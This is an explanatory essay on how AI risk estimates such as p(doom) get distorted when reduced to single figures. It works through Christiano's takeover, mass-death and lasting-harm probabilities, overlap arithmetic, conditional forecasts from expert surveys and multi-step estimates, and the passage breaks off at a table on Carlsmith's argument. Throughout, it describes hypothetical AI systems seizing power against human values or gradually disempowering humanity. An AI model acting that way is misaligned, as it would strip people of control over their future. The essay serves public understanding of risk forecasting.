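# How Detailed AI Risk Estimates Lose Their Meaning When Reduced to One Number

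## What an AI risk estimate has to specify

People who study advanced artificial intelligence often estimate the probability that it will end in disaster, informally called p(doom). In April 2023 Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had earlier worked at OpenAI, gave three main answers to the question of how likely a really bad outcome was: 22% that AI systems take over, 20% that most humans die within ten years of the arrival of AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete, and 46% that humanity irreversibly damages its future within those ten years. Public lists of experts' views nonetheless give a single figure of "50%" for Christiano. That figure goes back to a podcast remark that Bove (2023) reported in the Fortune article *OpenAI's former top safety researcher says there's a '10 to 20% chance'*.

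All of these figures are credences, which are people's degrees of belief in a claim, stated as probabilities. A credence differs from a measured frequency, such as an insurer's crash rate for young drivers, which comes from counting drivers and crashes. Nobody can count how often superhuman AI leads to disaster, because there is only one world to observe and nobody has built superhuman AI in it yet. The online explainer *What is "p(doom)"?* therefore treats p(doom) as a subjective probability rather than a frequency in a reference class, which is a group of cases that someone can count.

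Christiano acknowledged that he might say 50%, 66% or 33% on different days, usually without having learned anything new, and he advised readers to treat his percentages as having half a significant figure. At that precision, 46% and 50% are equivalent, so rounding to "50%" loses nothing meaningful. But a reader who sees the "50%" on a list can't tell which question it answers. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate whose research helped found modern AI, is more critical of such estimates. His own figure is 10–20%, yet he told CNN that anyone who offers such a probability is making a wild guess, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026).

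Critics also point to how widely the figures scatter. Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* compares this to a roomful of cardiologists who study the same scans and put the chance of heart failure anywhere from 0.1% to 99%. The criticism seems right against anyone who treats p(doom) as a measurement, but weaker against those who treat it as a credence. Unlike cardiologists, who have thousands of earlier patients to learn from and all know what heart failure is, people who estimate AI risk have no earlier cases and often answer different questions. Some of the scatter therefore comes from the wording, though nobody knows how much. Using words instead of numbers doesn't solve the problem. As *What is "p(doom)"?* points out, "I'm optimistic" may mean a risk below 1% to one speaker and below 20% to another.

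Many credences are also conditional. A conditional probability is the probability of one event assuming that another occurs. For example, the chance of a crash given an icy road can be high even in a town that rarely sees ice. Christiano made two conditional claims in September 2026, when he joined OpenAI's board. He wrote that if people build superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) without more robust alignment, he expects them to lose control of it permanently, and that if this happens, most people could die. Alignment means getting AI systems to pursue what people actually want. The statement, which appears in Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), does not imply any view of how likely people are to build superintelligence that way.

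### The outcomes

An AI takeover is an outcome in which AI systems that do not share human values govern the world. It can happen without extinction, since such systems could run everything and leave all eight billion people to live in comfort. Christiano expected a takeover to be bad on average because humanity would have given up control of its destiny, though he thought it might not be an objectively terrible future.

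Extinction is much narrower. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) defines it as the disappearance of every living member of *Homo sapiens*, so a catastrophe that kills billions but spares a few does not qualify. Christiano's 20% for "most humans die" covers any event that kills more than half of humanity. Extinction could also happen without an AI takeover. For example, people could fight a war with pathogens that AI helped them design, and everyone could die even though every AI system followed its users' instructions.

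An existential catastrophe is the permanent loss of most of humanity's future potential. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2002 definition covers both the end of all "Earth-originating intelligent life" and a future in which such life survives but can never become more than a fraction of what it might have been. Toby Ord's 2020 definition, the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, is similar. A collapse of civilization from which the survivors can never rebuild would therefore be an existential catastrophe, even without extinction or rule by machines. A disaster that kills most people would not be one if the survivors recover. Even extinction counts only on the assumption, which Sienicki and Sienicki state explicitly, that no descendants or other successors carry humanity's prospects forward.

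Disempowerment is humanity's lasting loss of meaningful influence over its own future. It can happen without a takeover in the sense above. For example, institutions might hand one decision after another to AI systems that care about people and govern well, each time for good reasons, until nobody has a realistic way to take the decisions back. Sienicki and Sienicki describe a gradual route of this kind, in which people end up with formal authority but no effective influence.

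Whether disempowerment is also an existential catastrophe depends on how much potential people lose and whose idea of potential one uses. Contributors to the discussion site LessWrong have argued over a future in which humans keep the solar system and live well there while AI systems take the billions of other reachable galaxies. One contributor argued that this clearly meets Bostrom's definition, although many people would not call it doom, so someone could consistently give doom a 20% probability and existential catastrophe a probability above 90%. Another replied that "Earth-originating intelligent life" in that definition might include the AI systems, in which case the potential need not be lost.

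### Six things to state

Naming the outcome is only part of the work. A complete estimate has six parts besides the number.

1. The outcome. A listener who does not know it cannot tell whether the speaker expects anyone to die.
2. The cause, which might be AI acting against its makers' wishes, people misusing AI, or some other disaster in a period that AI has sped up. One writer on the Effective Altruism Forum puts 2.6% on misaligned AI killing or disempowering everyone and about 8% on people using AI to bring about extinction or permanent disempowerment in other ways. If the two are merged, nobody can see which danger a remedy would have to address.
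3. The condition assumed. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked on AI safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the UK's AI Security Institute, gave a figure of 50% in October 2026 on the assumption that someone creates superintelligence. Without the assumption, a judgment about how dangerous a technology would be turns into a forecast that it will arrive and do the damage.
4. The time horizon, the period within which the event has to happen. When it is missing, no date ever comes on which the estimate counts as wrong, and comparison with other risks is guesswork. One of the experts in If Anyone Builds It's *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios* gives 50% over, in the expert's own words, "an undefined time period".
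5. Whose judgment it is. Hinton has said that his independent impression is above 50% and that he comes down to 10–20% once he allows for what other people think. Someone who does not know the source, or which of these two things the source is reporting, may count the same opinions twice.
6. How several judgments became one figure, where it stands for a group. If five people answer 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% and 82%, their median is 5% and their mean is 20%. A reader who has only the result cannot distinguish a worried group from a calm one with a single alarmed member.

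A short statement can supply most of these details. Evan Hubinger, who leads the Alignment Science team at the AI company Anthropic, said in September 2026 that he puts the odds of human extinction within the next decade above 10%. Axios reported this single number fairly, including the outcome, the decade, and Hubinger's remark that AI could kill all humans, which makes the cause plain. Hubinger didn't say whether his estimate depends on any condition, though his wording suggests it doesn't. The same article says that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gives a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly". Amodei may have had a definite outcome and period in mind, but readers can't tell what they were.

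### Where "p(doom)" came from and what people mean by it

The term p(doom) originally referred to the end of the world from any cause. Its first known use seems to be a May 2009 comment on LessWrong by the programmer Tim Tyler, who was a sceptic. Tyler argued that people had predicted the end of the world for thousands of years, and asked why they had overestimated p(doom) so consistently. One suggestion was that frightening people is good marketing. LessWrong's readers and AI researchers later adopted the term as shorthand for danger from AI. It spread more widely in 2023, after OpenAI released GPT-4 and prominent scientists began to give public warnings. It reached a mass audience in September 2026, when a resignation post by Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, drew over 110 million views, according to Axios.

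People use "p(doom)" to mean different things. In *Stop talking about p(doom)*, Isaac King (2024) lists some of the meanings he has encountered. One person means the probability that AI kills everyone within five to ten years, another within 80 to 200 years. Others mean the probability that everyone dies shortly after the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people at every kind of task), or shortly after superintelligence. The podcaster Lex Fridman apparently means the probability that AI ever kills us, and many people include nuclear war and climate change. King argues that different disputes bear on each meaning. Someone who doubts that today's language models can become AGI has a reason to give a low figure for the next ten years. But that doubt has no bearing on what would happen if AGI did arrive, so the same person might give a very high figure for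 everyone dying shortly afterwards.

A reader's comment beneath King's essay gives an example of two people who mean different things by p(doom). Alice's p(doom) is 90%, by which she means that humanity will probably lose control of its future; she is not especially worried that AI will kill everyone. Bob's is 5%. He thinks disempowerment is 95% likely, but he does not count it as doom because he accepts it as a consequence of building AI. Their p(doom) figures are 85 percentage points apart, yet they differ by only five points on the likelihood of disempowerment, and Bob is the more pessimistic. They disagree about whether losing control is acceptable, which they could not tell from the two figures.

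Two people who give the same p(doom) may expect different outcomes. As *taboo p doom* notes, one may expect AI to strip humans for their atoms, while the other expects a slow disempowerment in which nobody dies and everyone may live well. Preventing these outcomes would probably take different measures.

The organiser of a small poll on the Effective Altruism Forum asked respondents to pick the mildest scenario they would still consider doom. The scale ran from mass suffering and extinction, through a thousand or so people living in a space station forever and a bloodless AI takeover after which human welfare rises rapidly, to a future in which every group gains but inequality grows. Twenty-one people answered, and about 80% of them did not count disempowerment as doom. They were a self-selected group from one community, so the 80% can't be assumed to hold for AI researchers or anyone else.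 But they disagreed about what counts as doom even though they were familiar with the subject.

Answers to the poll's other questions show how much the choice can change an estimate. Assuming that AGI arrives, one participant gave a 15% chance of a catastrophe with mass loss of life and a 60% chance of disempowerment without mass loss of life. These outcomes are mutually exclusive by definition, so the same beliefs give a p(doom) of either 15% or about 75%, depending only on whether disempowerment counts as doom.

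King advises dropping the term p(doom). Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the most pessimistic and best-known writers on AI risk, also dislikes it, partly because people who give the same number may have wildly different models of what will happen. According to *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"*, he would instead ask people what minimum policy they think would prevent extinction. *In partial defence of p(doom)* argues that the number is useful because most people have never heard the arguments about AI risk. An honest number quickly tells them how worried someone is and invites them to ask why, which leads to a fuller answer. That seems a good reason to keep asking for probabilities, but the essay recommends answering the question of how likely AI is to kill everyone, which already specifies the outcome and the cause.

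## Why the probabilities of takeover, mass death and lasting harm cannot be added

Christiano wrote his April 2023 post after people misread some numbers he had given on a podcast. The post is a decomposed estimate, with separate probabilities for different outcomes and causes. It breaks each of its three totals into parts, which show how far the totals overlap.

The 22% probability of an AI takeover is the sum of 15% for a takeover by AI systems that humans build and 7% for the case in which those systems don't take over but build even smarter AI, and a takeover happens later. These two probabilities can be added because at most one of the cases can happen.

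Christiano's 20% probability that most humans die within ten years of powerful AI consists of 11 points for deaths because of a takeover and 9 points for deaths from other causes, such as more destructive wars and terrorism. Those other deaths could be a direct consequence of building AI or come during the rapid change shortly afterwards.

The 46% for irreversible damage to humanity's future includes the whole 22% for takeover and the same 9% for deaths from other causes. The remaining 15 percentage points cover other ways humanity could ruin its prospects while technology changes quickly, such as driving itself crazy, creating a permanent dystopia or making unwise commitments.

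Someone who sees only the three totals might add them. The sum is 88%, which isn't the probability of anything. A future in which AI takes over and most people die counts towards all three totals, so those 11 points go into the sum three times. Takeovers that most people survive go in twice, and so do mass deaths without a takeover. Only the last 15 points go in once:

3 × 11 + 2 × 11 + 2 × 9 + 15 = 88

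The mistake is easy to miss because 88% could be a real probability, but more pessimistic figures would make it obvious. Christiano told one commenter that someone confident that takeover is a real problem and hard to fix might reasonably double his takeover probabilities. If deaths from takeover double as well, the three totals become 44%, 31% and 68%, which add up to 143%.

### The addition rule

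For any two events A and B, the probability that at least one of them happens is

P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B)

Adding P(A) and P(B) double-counts the cases in which both events happen, so P(A and B) has to be subtracted once. If A is a takeover and B is the death of most humans, Christiano's figures give a 22 + 20 − 11 = 31% chance that at least one of them happens. When two events can't both happen, P(A and B) is zero and simple addition works, as it did for the two routes to takeover.

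For three events, the rule is to add the three probabilities, subtract the overlap of each pair, and add back the probability that all three happen, which the subtraction has removed entirely. For Christiano's totals this gives 88 − (11 + 22 + 20) + 11 = 46. This equals his total for lasting harm because he counted every takeover and every mass death as lasting harm.

A reader who knows the 22% for takeover and the 20% for mass death, but not the 11%, can't work out the chance that at least one of them happens. It could be anywhere from 22%, if every mass death came from a takeover (an overlap of 20 points), to 42%, if takeovers never killed most people (no overlap).

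Treating the two events as independent would also give the wrong total. It would put the overlap at 22% of 20%, or 4.4%, and the chance of at least one event at 37.6%. Christiano's overlap is 11%, two and a half times as large, because he thinks a takeover makes mass death much more likely. On his figures, most people die in half of the futures with a takeover (11 of 22), but in only about 12% of those without one (9 of 78).

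### One hundred futures

The overlaps are easier to follow as counts. Imagine 100 equally likely futures and sort them so that each belongs to exactly one group.

| Group | Futures | Takeover? | Most humans die? | Lasting harm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI takes over and most humans die | 11 | yes | yes | yes |
| AI takes over and most humans survive | 11 | yes | no | yes |
| No takeover, but most humans die | 9 | no | yes | yes |
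| Some other irreversible damage | 15 | no | no | yes |
| None of these | 54 | no | no | no |

These groups can be added in any combination. For example, humanity's future is ruined while most people stay alive in 11 + 15 = 26 of the futures, more than the 20 in which most people die. The three totals are not enough to calculate that 26 without knowing how they overlap.

The 54 remaining futures are not all good. They could include a disaster that kills a third of humanity before the survivors recover, or irreversible damage eleven years after powerful AI arrives.

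Even this table leaves open how some of the categories overlap. *Graphical Representations of Paul Christiano's Doom Model* collects readers' diagrams of the figures, including one by Michael Trazzi in which bands of different widths flow from one category into the next. The post describes that diagram favorably but says its specific flows are probably guesses. Some guessing is unavoidable because Christiano didn't say how the route to takeover relates to whether most people die. He attributes 15 of the 22 takeovers to AI that humans built directly and 7 to the longer route, and his figures imply that most people die in 11 of the 22. Since the longer route accounts for only 7 takeovers, at least 4 of the 11 deadly ones must involve AI that humans built directly, and all 11 might. If AI that humans built directly takes over, the chance that most people die could therefore be anywhere from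 27% (4 out of 15) to 73% (11 out of 15).

### Working backwards from 46%

Suppose Christiano's estimate becomes known only by its 46% chance that humanity's future is irreversibly damaged within ten years of powerful AI, and a reader wants to know how likely he thinks extinction is. Extinction in that period would be one form of such damage, so it can't be more likely than 46%, although people who answer surveys sometimes break this rule. The probability of extinction could also be as low as zero. One person might say 46% and expect everyone to die in all of those futures, while another might say 46% and always expect a permanent dystopia in which nobody dies.

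Christiano's 20% estimate for most humans dying lowers the upper limit on extinction to 20%. The probability of extinction could be much lower, because the 20% also includes outcomes such as a war that leaves three billion survivors. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that people live far apart and depend on infrastructure to different degrees, so a process that devastated global institutions would need some further mechanism to kill all the survivors.

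Christiano added in the comments that his 20% was fairly close to the fraction of humanity he expected to be killed, averaged over all the possibilities. This suggests that he had very deadly events in mind. If 60% of people died in each of the 20 futures, those futures would contribute only 12 percentage points to the average, and smaller disasters would have to account for the rest. But the average doesn't determine how likely extinction is. If 99% of people died in each of the 20 futures, the average would be 19.8%, yet about 80 million people would survive every time and the probability of extinction would be zero.

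The upper limit also applies only to the first ten years. If people lived under AI rule for thirty years and then died out, their extinction would not count toward the 20%. The probability that humans eventually go extinct could therefore be higher than 20%.

A reader who takes 46% as the chance that AI systems seize power and kill everyone within the decade overstates Christiano's estimate at least fourfold, because it can't be above 11%. But the 22% for takeover leaves out more than half of the lasting harm he expected. One commenter, whose own figure for irreversible damage was 80–90%, had thought Christiano's was closer to 20% than to 50%. The same commenter asked what to call the 46%, since "AI risk" seemed wrong when, in Christiano's view, more than half of that figure doesn't come from AI taking over.

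### Loose ends in the post

A commenter noticed that the 11% chance that a takeover kills most people and the 22% chance of a takeover cover different periods. The 11% is part of the 20%, so it stops ten years after powerful AI, while the 22% has no stated end. Dividing 11 by 22 therefore gives only a minimum of 50% for the share of takeovers in which most people die, because it leaves out takeovers that kill most people later. In the commenter's example, later deaths add 3 points, which raises the share to 14 out of 22, or 64%.

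When another commenter asked about the time limit, Christiano replied that almost all of the takeover probability falls within ten years of powerful AI, and that his views weren't precise enough to draw the distinction. His reply addresses when a takeover would happen, but people could still die long after it. The 11 takeovers in the table that most humans survive could therefore include some in which most humans die after the first decade.

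Christiano used the same 9% for two different outcomes. In the breakdown of mass death, it is the chance that more than half of humanity dies for reasons other than a takeover. In the breakdown of lasting harm, he called it "additional extinction probability". He acknowledged in the comments that he had implicitly assumed the two were very similar, that this was imprecise, and that he wasn't sure exactly what his view was. The assumption matters because survivors of a mass death might recover. If they recovered in a third of these cases, the total for lasting harm would fall from 46% to 43%. The chance of at least one of the three outcomes would stay at 46%, because those cases would still count as mass death.

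A correction of three points is tiny for numbers that Christiano gave to only "0.5 significant figures", a precision with no standard definition. One possible reading is to round each number to whichever of 1%, 3%, 10%, 30% and 100% is closest in proportion. Then 22%, 20% and 46% all become 30%, and all the smaller parts, from 7% to 15%, become 10%. The three totals would still mean different things, and extinction still couldn't be more likely than mass death, however rough the numbers. It also makes sense to do the arithmetic before rounding, because otherwise the two routes to takeover would be 10% each but have to add up to 30%.

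Christiano also wrote that only the 15% for takeover by AI that humans build was really related to his day job, and that he had thought about the other questions only a bit, in passing. He didn't recommend deferring to the 15%, and he advised more firmly against deferring to his other estimates. So 31 of the 46 percentage points concern matters on which he claimed no special knowledge.

His summary in words may be more useful than any of the totals. He thought the world was reasonably robust against extinction but not against takeover or other failures, because no outside feedback would push it back on course. Readers can agree or disagree with this view without deciding whether the right figure is 33% or 66%, but they couldn't have inferred it from "46%".

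### A formal version

Sienicki and Sienicki separate the outcomes in a similar way, using the notation of probability theory. They consider three permanent endpoints: human extinction (E_bio), the irreversible loss of the capacity for a viable civilization (E_civ), and the permanent loss of meaningful human influence (E_agency). Existential catastrophe, E, is the union of the three:

E = E_bio ∪ E_civ ∪ E_agency

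The symbol ∪ means "or", so E happens if at least one of the endpoints does, and a future that reaches all three counts once. The endpoints can be expected to overlap, because people who die also lose all their influence. The paper therefore treats the disempowerment of people who survive as a distinct part of E_agency, much as the table above separates takeovers that most humans survive from those they don't.

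Avoiding E means avoiding all three endpoints. The authors warn that multiplying the separate chances of avoiding each endpoint doesn't generally give the chance of avoiding all three, because the endpoints may not be independent. As an invented example, suppose each endpoint has a probability of 20%. If the three always happen together, the chance of avoiding them all is 80%. If no two ever happen together, it is 40%. If they are independent, it is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%.

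They also divide E according to whether a civilization-scale catastrophe, C, takes place:

P(E) = P(E and C) + P(E and not C)

Adding is correct here because C either happens or doesn't. The last term includes a gradual loss of human influence without any disaster, and the authors say that anyone who leaves it out must explicitly assume it is zero. Christiano's figures suggest how large it could be. If C is mass death, and every mass death does lasting harm, as he assumed, the two terms are 20% and 26%. An estimate that considered only mass death would then miss more than half of the probability of lasting harm.

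The two sets of categories don't match exactly. A permanent dystopia under a human dictator belongs to Christiano's last 15%, but it is less clear whether it counts as humanity losing its influence in the sense of E_agency. Sienicki and Sienicki don't specify how influence has to be shared among people. They also give no probabilities, so their paper can't be used to check whether Christiano's figures are reasonable.

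Estimates can't be combined directly if they assume different conditions, cover different periods or define the outcomes differently. For example, Christiano's 22% accounts for the efforts he expects people to make to prevent a takeover, so it shouldn't be added to the higher figures he gave for a world without such efforts.

### Other people's breakdowns

Another commenter on Christiano's post gave 24% for takeover, 31% for doom, 36% for things being fine and 33% for outcomes that fit none of these categories. These add up to 124% because takeover is part of doom, and the other three figures add up to 100%. The commenter thought that many humans would live reasonable lives in about half of the takeovers, and so put the chance of everyone dying at 15–20%. A list that reported only "31%" would leave out both that lower estimate and the 33% for outcomes that fit no category.

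Matthew Adelstein, who blogs as Bentham's Bulldog, gives 2.6% for misaligned AI and about 8% for other uses of AI. Both figures come from his review of a book in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superintelligence would kill everyone. They are easy to mistake for the philosopher William MacAskill's, because Adelstein quotes MacAskill's view of the risk just before stating his own. Max Harms, an alignment researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute who published a reply, names Bentham's Bulldog as the reviewer.

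Adelstein gets the 2.6% by multiplying five probabilities. He gives 90% to people building superintelligent agents, 30% to current training methods failing to prevent catastrophic misalignment, 30% to better methods failing as well, 40% to people not shutting AI down after a near miss, and 80% to AI then being able to kill or disempower everyone:

0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8 ≈ 0.026

These probabilities can be multiplied even if the steps aren't independent, because each one assumes that the earlier safeguards have failed. The result still depends on whether the inputs are right. Liron Shapira, whose own figure is 50%, raised the objection known as the multiple stage fallacy when Adelstein appeared on his podcast, Doom Debates. The objection is that almost anything can be made to look unlikely if one splits it into enough steps and is reluctant to give any step a very high probability. Adelstein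 himself notes in his review that five steps at 90% each come to only 59%.

Adelstein first defines the 2.6% as the chance that misaligned AI kills or disempowers everyone, but later calls it his credence in extinction from misalignment. Only the first description fits his calculation, because the last step includes disempowerment. His probability of extinction from misalignment is therefore at most 2.6%, and he doesn't say in the review how much lower it is.

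The 8% for other uses of AI and the 2.6% can be added to give 10.6% only if they don't overlap and they cover the same years. Adelstein says that the 8% refers to the near future but gives no period for the 2.6%. The podcast notes put his forecast below 10%, which fits either number alone but not the sum. Adelstein uses "p(doom)" for the 2.6%. The closest match among Christiano's figures is the 22% for takeover, and comparing the 2.6% with the 46% would make the two men seem further apart than they are.

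In an endnote to his 2022 book about the long-term future, MacAskill put the probability of misaligned AI takeover this century at around 3%. He later mentioned a range of 1–10% for existential risk from AI, but added that "it depends on what exactly you mean by that". He also expects humanity to handle the future badly even if alignment goes well, so his low figure for takeover doesn't mean he is optimistic about the future as a whole.

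Vitalik Buterin, who created the blockchain Ethereum, has also been on Shapira's podcast. According to a LessWrong commenter, he gave about 12% for doom and at least 9% for extinction by 2050. If all such extinctions count as doom, the probability of extinction by 2050 given doom is at least 9 ÷ 12, or 75%. The commenter thought this was far too high and gave 60% for doom and 10% for extinction by 2050, a ratio of 17%. The commenter's p(doom) is five times Buterin's, but their probabilities of extinction by 2050 are almost the same.

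The 75% is uncertain, partly because "about 12%" could mean 11% or 13%, which would change the ratio to 82% or 69%. The commenter also doesn't say whether Buterin's 9% was for extinction from any cause. If it includes causes unrelated to AI, such as a pandemic, only part of the 9% counts as AI doom and the ratio is lower.

In an earlier interview, in 2024, Rob Wiblin of the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours reminded Buterin that he had put the probability of "a terrible outcome from AI, like extinction" at around 10%. Buterin replied that he had probably moved down to 9% or 8%. The word "like" leaves it unclear which other outcomes that single figure covers. If the commenter's account is right, Buterin has since given at least 9% for extinction by 2050. Someone who saw only the two 9% figures would think his view hadn't changed, although his figure for bad outcomes in general seems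 to have risen to 12%.

The commenter also compared Buterin with Christiano, whose figures imply that extinction makes up at most 43% of doom (20 ÷ 46). The commenter guessed that everyone dies in fewer than 70% of the cases in which most people die, and so lowered this share to under 30%. Buterin seems to expect a larger share of doom to involve extinction, but the two ratios cover different periods. Buterin's ends in 2050, while Christiano's ends ten years after powerful AI arrives. If powerful AI arrived in 2045 and everyone died in 2054, the deaths would count towards Christiano's 20% but not Buterin's 9%.

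## Estimates that hold only under a condition

Christiano's ten-year limit starts only when powerful AI arrives, and many other estimates of AI risk are also conditional. Three conditions are often dropped before a figure reaches the public: that human-level AI arrives, that progress is fast, and that nobody makes a serious effort at safety. An estimate that assumes one of these conditions can be several times as high as the same person's estimate without it.

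### If human-level AI arrives

The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which includes AI scientists, people from the AI industry, economists and superforecasters, who are generalist forecasters with a record of high accuracy on short-term questions. In April and May 2026 the institute asked how likely it is that, before 2100, more than half of the panel will agree that AGI exists. The median expert gave 80%. The experts also forecast the year this would happen, assuming it does, and their median was 2050.

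The institute published both answers in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), under a heading that includes the words "a median forecast that it will occur by 2050". The text below the heading states the condition, but someone who reads only the heading will think that the experts see a 50% chance of AGI by 2050. Without the condition, the probability is about 80% × 50% = 40%, and it reaches 50% around 2058 if one interpolates between the dates the institute reports. These figures are approximate because they treat the median answers to two questions as one person's answers. But anyone who thinks AGI might never arrive must have a later 50% date than they would if they assumed it will arrive.

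The same step applies to estimates of risk. Suppose someone gives a 20% chance of an AI takeover if AGI arrives, thinks a takeover impossible without it, and agrees with the median expert about when AGI will arrive. The chance that AGI arrives this century and leads to a takeover is then 16%, and the chance that it arrives by 2050 and leads to one is 8%. This person could truthfully answer a question about p(doom) with 20%, 16% or 8%.

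### If progress is fast

The panel's ninth survey, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026, asked about a global catastrophe directly caused by AI, defined as one that kills more than 10% of the people alive at the start of a five-year period by its end. The panel also forecast such catastrophes from any cause. The forecasters answered under different assumptions about how far AI will have progressed by 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid scenario, it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the median expert's answers, and the last two columns below are calculated from them.

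| Catastrophe by | Slow progress | Rapid progress | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% | 12.5 | 0.92 points |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% | 5 | 4 points |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% | 5 | 8 points |

The institute summarises these figures as a "roughly 5x" increase in risk. That fits 2050 and 2100, but by 2030 the increase is more than twelvefold. One likely reason is that the scenarios describe AI only up to 2030. Progress that is slow until then can still speed up in the 2030s, so the 2% for 2100 includes some futures in which very powerful AI arrives late.

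The fivefold ratio also doesn't isolate the danger that rapid progress adds. A world in which AI advances quickly may differ from a slow one in other ways, such as fiercer competition between countries, and the forecasters' figures reflect all of those differences. The institute says that the scenarios only partially identify the additional risk. In their written reasons, optimists and pessimists agreed that fast progress is more dangerous because it leaves society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a catastrophe would reach the 10% threshold, since some expected smaller disasters to prompt protective laws first.

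Experts also expect rapid progress to bring benefits. The institute's next survey, reported in *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, used the same kind of condition for benefits. The median expert expected US life expectancy in 2100 to be 95 years after rapid progress and 85 after slow progress. An article that quoted the 10% risk without its condition, next to the 85 years, would combine a risk estimated for rapid progress with a life expectancy estimated for slow progress.

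Another answer from the ninth survey is easy to misquote because it is conditional. Assuming that an AI-driven event kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage at some point, experts and superforecasters both gave 50% odds that it would happen by 2035. The median expert put the chance of such an event by 2050 at 62%, so the figure for 2035 without the assumption is about 31%.

### Combining the scenarios

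To get from conditional figures to an unconditional one, a forecaster also needs to know how likely each condition is. The rule for combining them is the law of total probability. If C is the catastrophe, and progress must be either slow or rapid, then

P(C) = P(C | slow) × P(slow) + P(C | rapid) × P(rapid)

The vertical bar means "given", so P(C | slow) is the probability of the catastrophe if progress is slow. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that slow progress has a probability of 75% and rapid progress 25%. The risk by 2100 is then

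0.75 × 2% + 0.25 × 10% = 4%

With the same weights, the risk is 2% by 2050 and 0.31% by 2030. If the two scenarios are equally likely, the risk by 2100 rises to 6%. Only someone certain of rapid progress should give 10% as their overall estimate.

Real forecasters also have to consider the middle. The institute's write-up gives risk figures for slow and rapid progress only, and it doesn't say whether the panel answered for a moderate scenario too. LEAP's first survey did include one, as did a separate study in which Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, asked economists how likely each scenario was. On average, the economists gave 38.6% to slow progress, 47.4% to moderate and 14.0% to rapid. If these weights are right, the two published risk figures cover only about half of the probability. Suppose the risk by 2100 under moderate progress lies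 somewhere between the other two, from 2% to 10%. The unconditional risk is then between 3.1% and 6.9%, and most of that range comes from not knowing the middle figure. (Without the moderate scenario, the economists' other two weights rescale to 73% and 27%, close to the illustrative ones above.)

Karger and colleagues also collected unconditional forecasts of economic growth and other outcomes, and checked them against the conditional ones. An unconditional forecast of a probability or an average must fall within the range of the conditional forecasts. The researchers contacted participants whose answers failed the checks and let them revise.

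Weights like these are easy to get wrong. A LEAP survey asked experts what percentage of the panel would choose "rapid" as the best description of progress in 2030. The average expert answered 23%, which an early report wrongly described as the chance of rapid progress by 2030. titotal points out the error in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*. An expert might give rapid progress a 23% chance, and expect 90% of panelists to choose "rapid" if it happens and 20% to choose it if it doesn't. That expert should answer 0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20%, or about 36%. The institute corrected its wording, but titotal suspects that many respondents also misread the question, in which case nobody can tell what the 23% measures.

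The panel's 2% applies to a slow scenario in which AI still improves, so it isn't an estimate of the risk if AI stops improving. Yarrow Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, quotes the first survey's version of the scenario, in which AI can handle roughly half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours. Bouchard thought this was far too much progress for the lowest option. A co-author of the report replied that some people thought the slow scenario had already arrived.

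People who assume the same scenario may still give very different risk estimates. Karger and colleagues found that experts' disagreement about the long-run economy came mainly from different views of what very capable AI would do, rather than how soon it would exist. Their study didn't cover catastrophic risk, but the same may be true there.

### If nobody tries to prevent it

In the comments on his 2023 post, Christiano put the chance of a takeover by AI that humans build at about 50% if nobody tries to prevent one, and at 15% with the efforts he expected. A report that gave the 50% as his forecast would leave out the work he expected people to do. Citing the 15% as evidence that the work is unnecessary would also be a mistake, because the figure is that low only if people do it.

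Christiano doubted that "no effort" was a fully coherent condition. AI companies have commercial reasons to sell products that do what customers want, and he thought that might even be enough to solve the problem. If a company fixes a dangerous fault for this reason, it is unclear whether that counts as an effort to avoid takeover. He also found it hard to separate voluntary measures from government regulation. The estimate also depends on how long the lack of effort lasts. If people never made any effort, he thought an eventual takeover might be 80–90% likely, provided nothing else went wrong first.

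The commenter Christiano was answering had given a figure of at least 95%, but then explained that it assumed that whatever measures people try turn out to be insufficient. That is a much stronger condition than people making no effort, because the problem might turn out to be easy even if nobody works on it. If people's efforts are insufficient, the problem was by definition too hard for them, so a figure close to 100% follows almost from the wording. Part of the disagreement with Christiano's 50% was still real, since he said he had little idea how serious a problem takeover would turn out to be.

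An estimate can also assume a level of effort between none and what people are likely to do. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked experts about 24 kinds of AI risk under two assumptions. Under "business as usual", which MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* explains as organisations and governments continuing their existing practices without adding measures specific to AI, the experts' average probability of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 was above 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. Under "pragmatic mitigations", it stayed above 10% for only five, but above 5% for all 24.

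A headline that experts see 18 catastrophic AI risks would therefore apply only to a world that adds no further protection. Readers would also need to know what counts as a catastrophe, because the study's definition includes a million deaths, $100 billion in damage, or the collapse of democratic norms. The study's figures can't be compared with LEAP's 1% for 2030, which covers only events that kill hundreds of millions of people.

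### Carlsmith's six steps

Some estimates consist entirely of conditional probabilities. The best-known example is *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), in which Joseph Carlsmith, then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe from misaligned AI by 2070. He considered AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science, business or military strategy; that make and carry out plans; and that understand what gaining power over people would allow them to do.

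His argument has six steps, and he estimates the probability of each assuming that all the earlier ones hold. The last two columns of the table follow from his figures.

| Step | Probability | All steps so far hold | Catastrophe, once this step holds |
|---|---|---|---|
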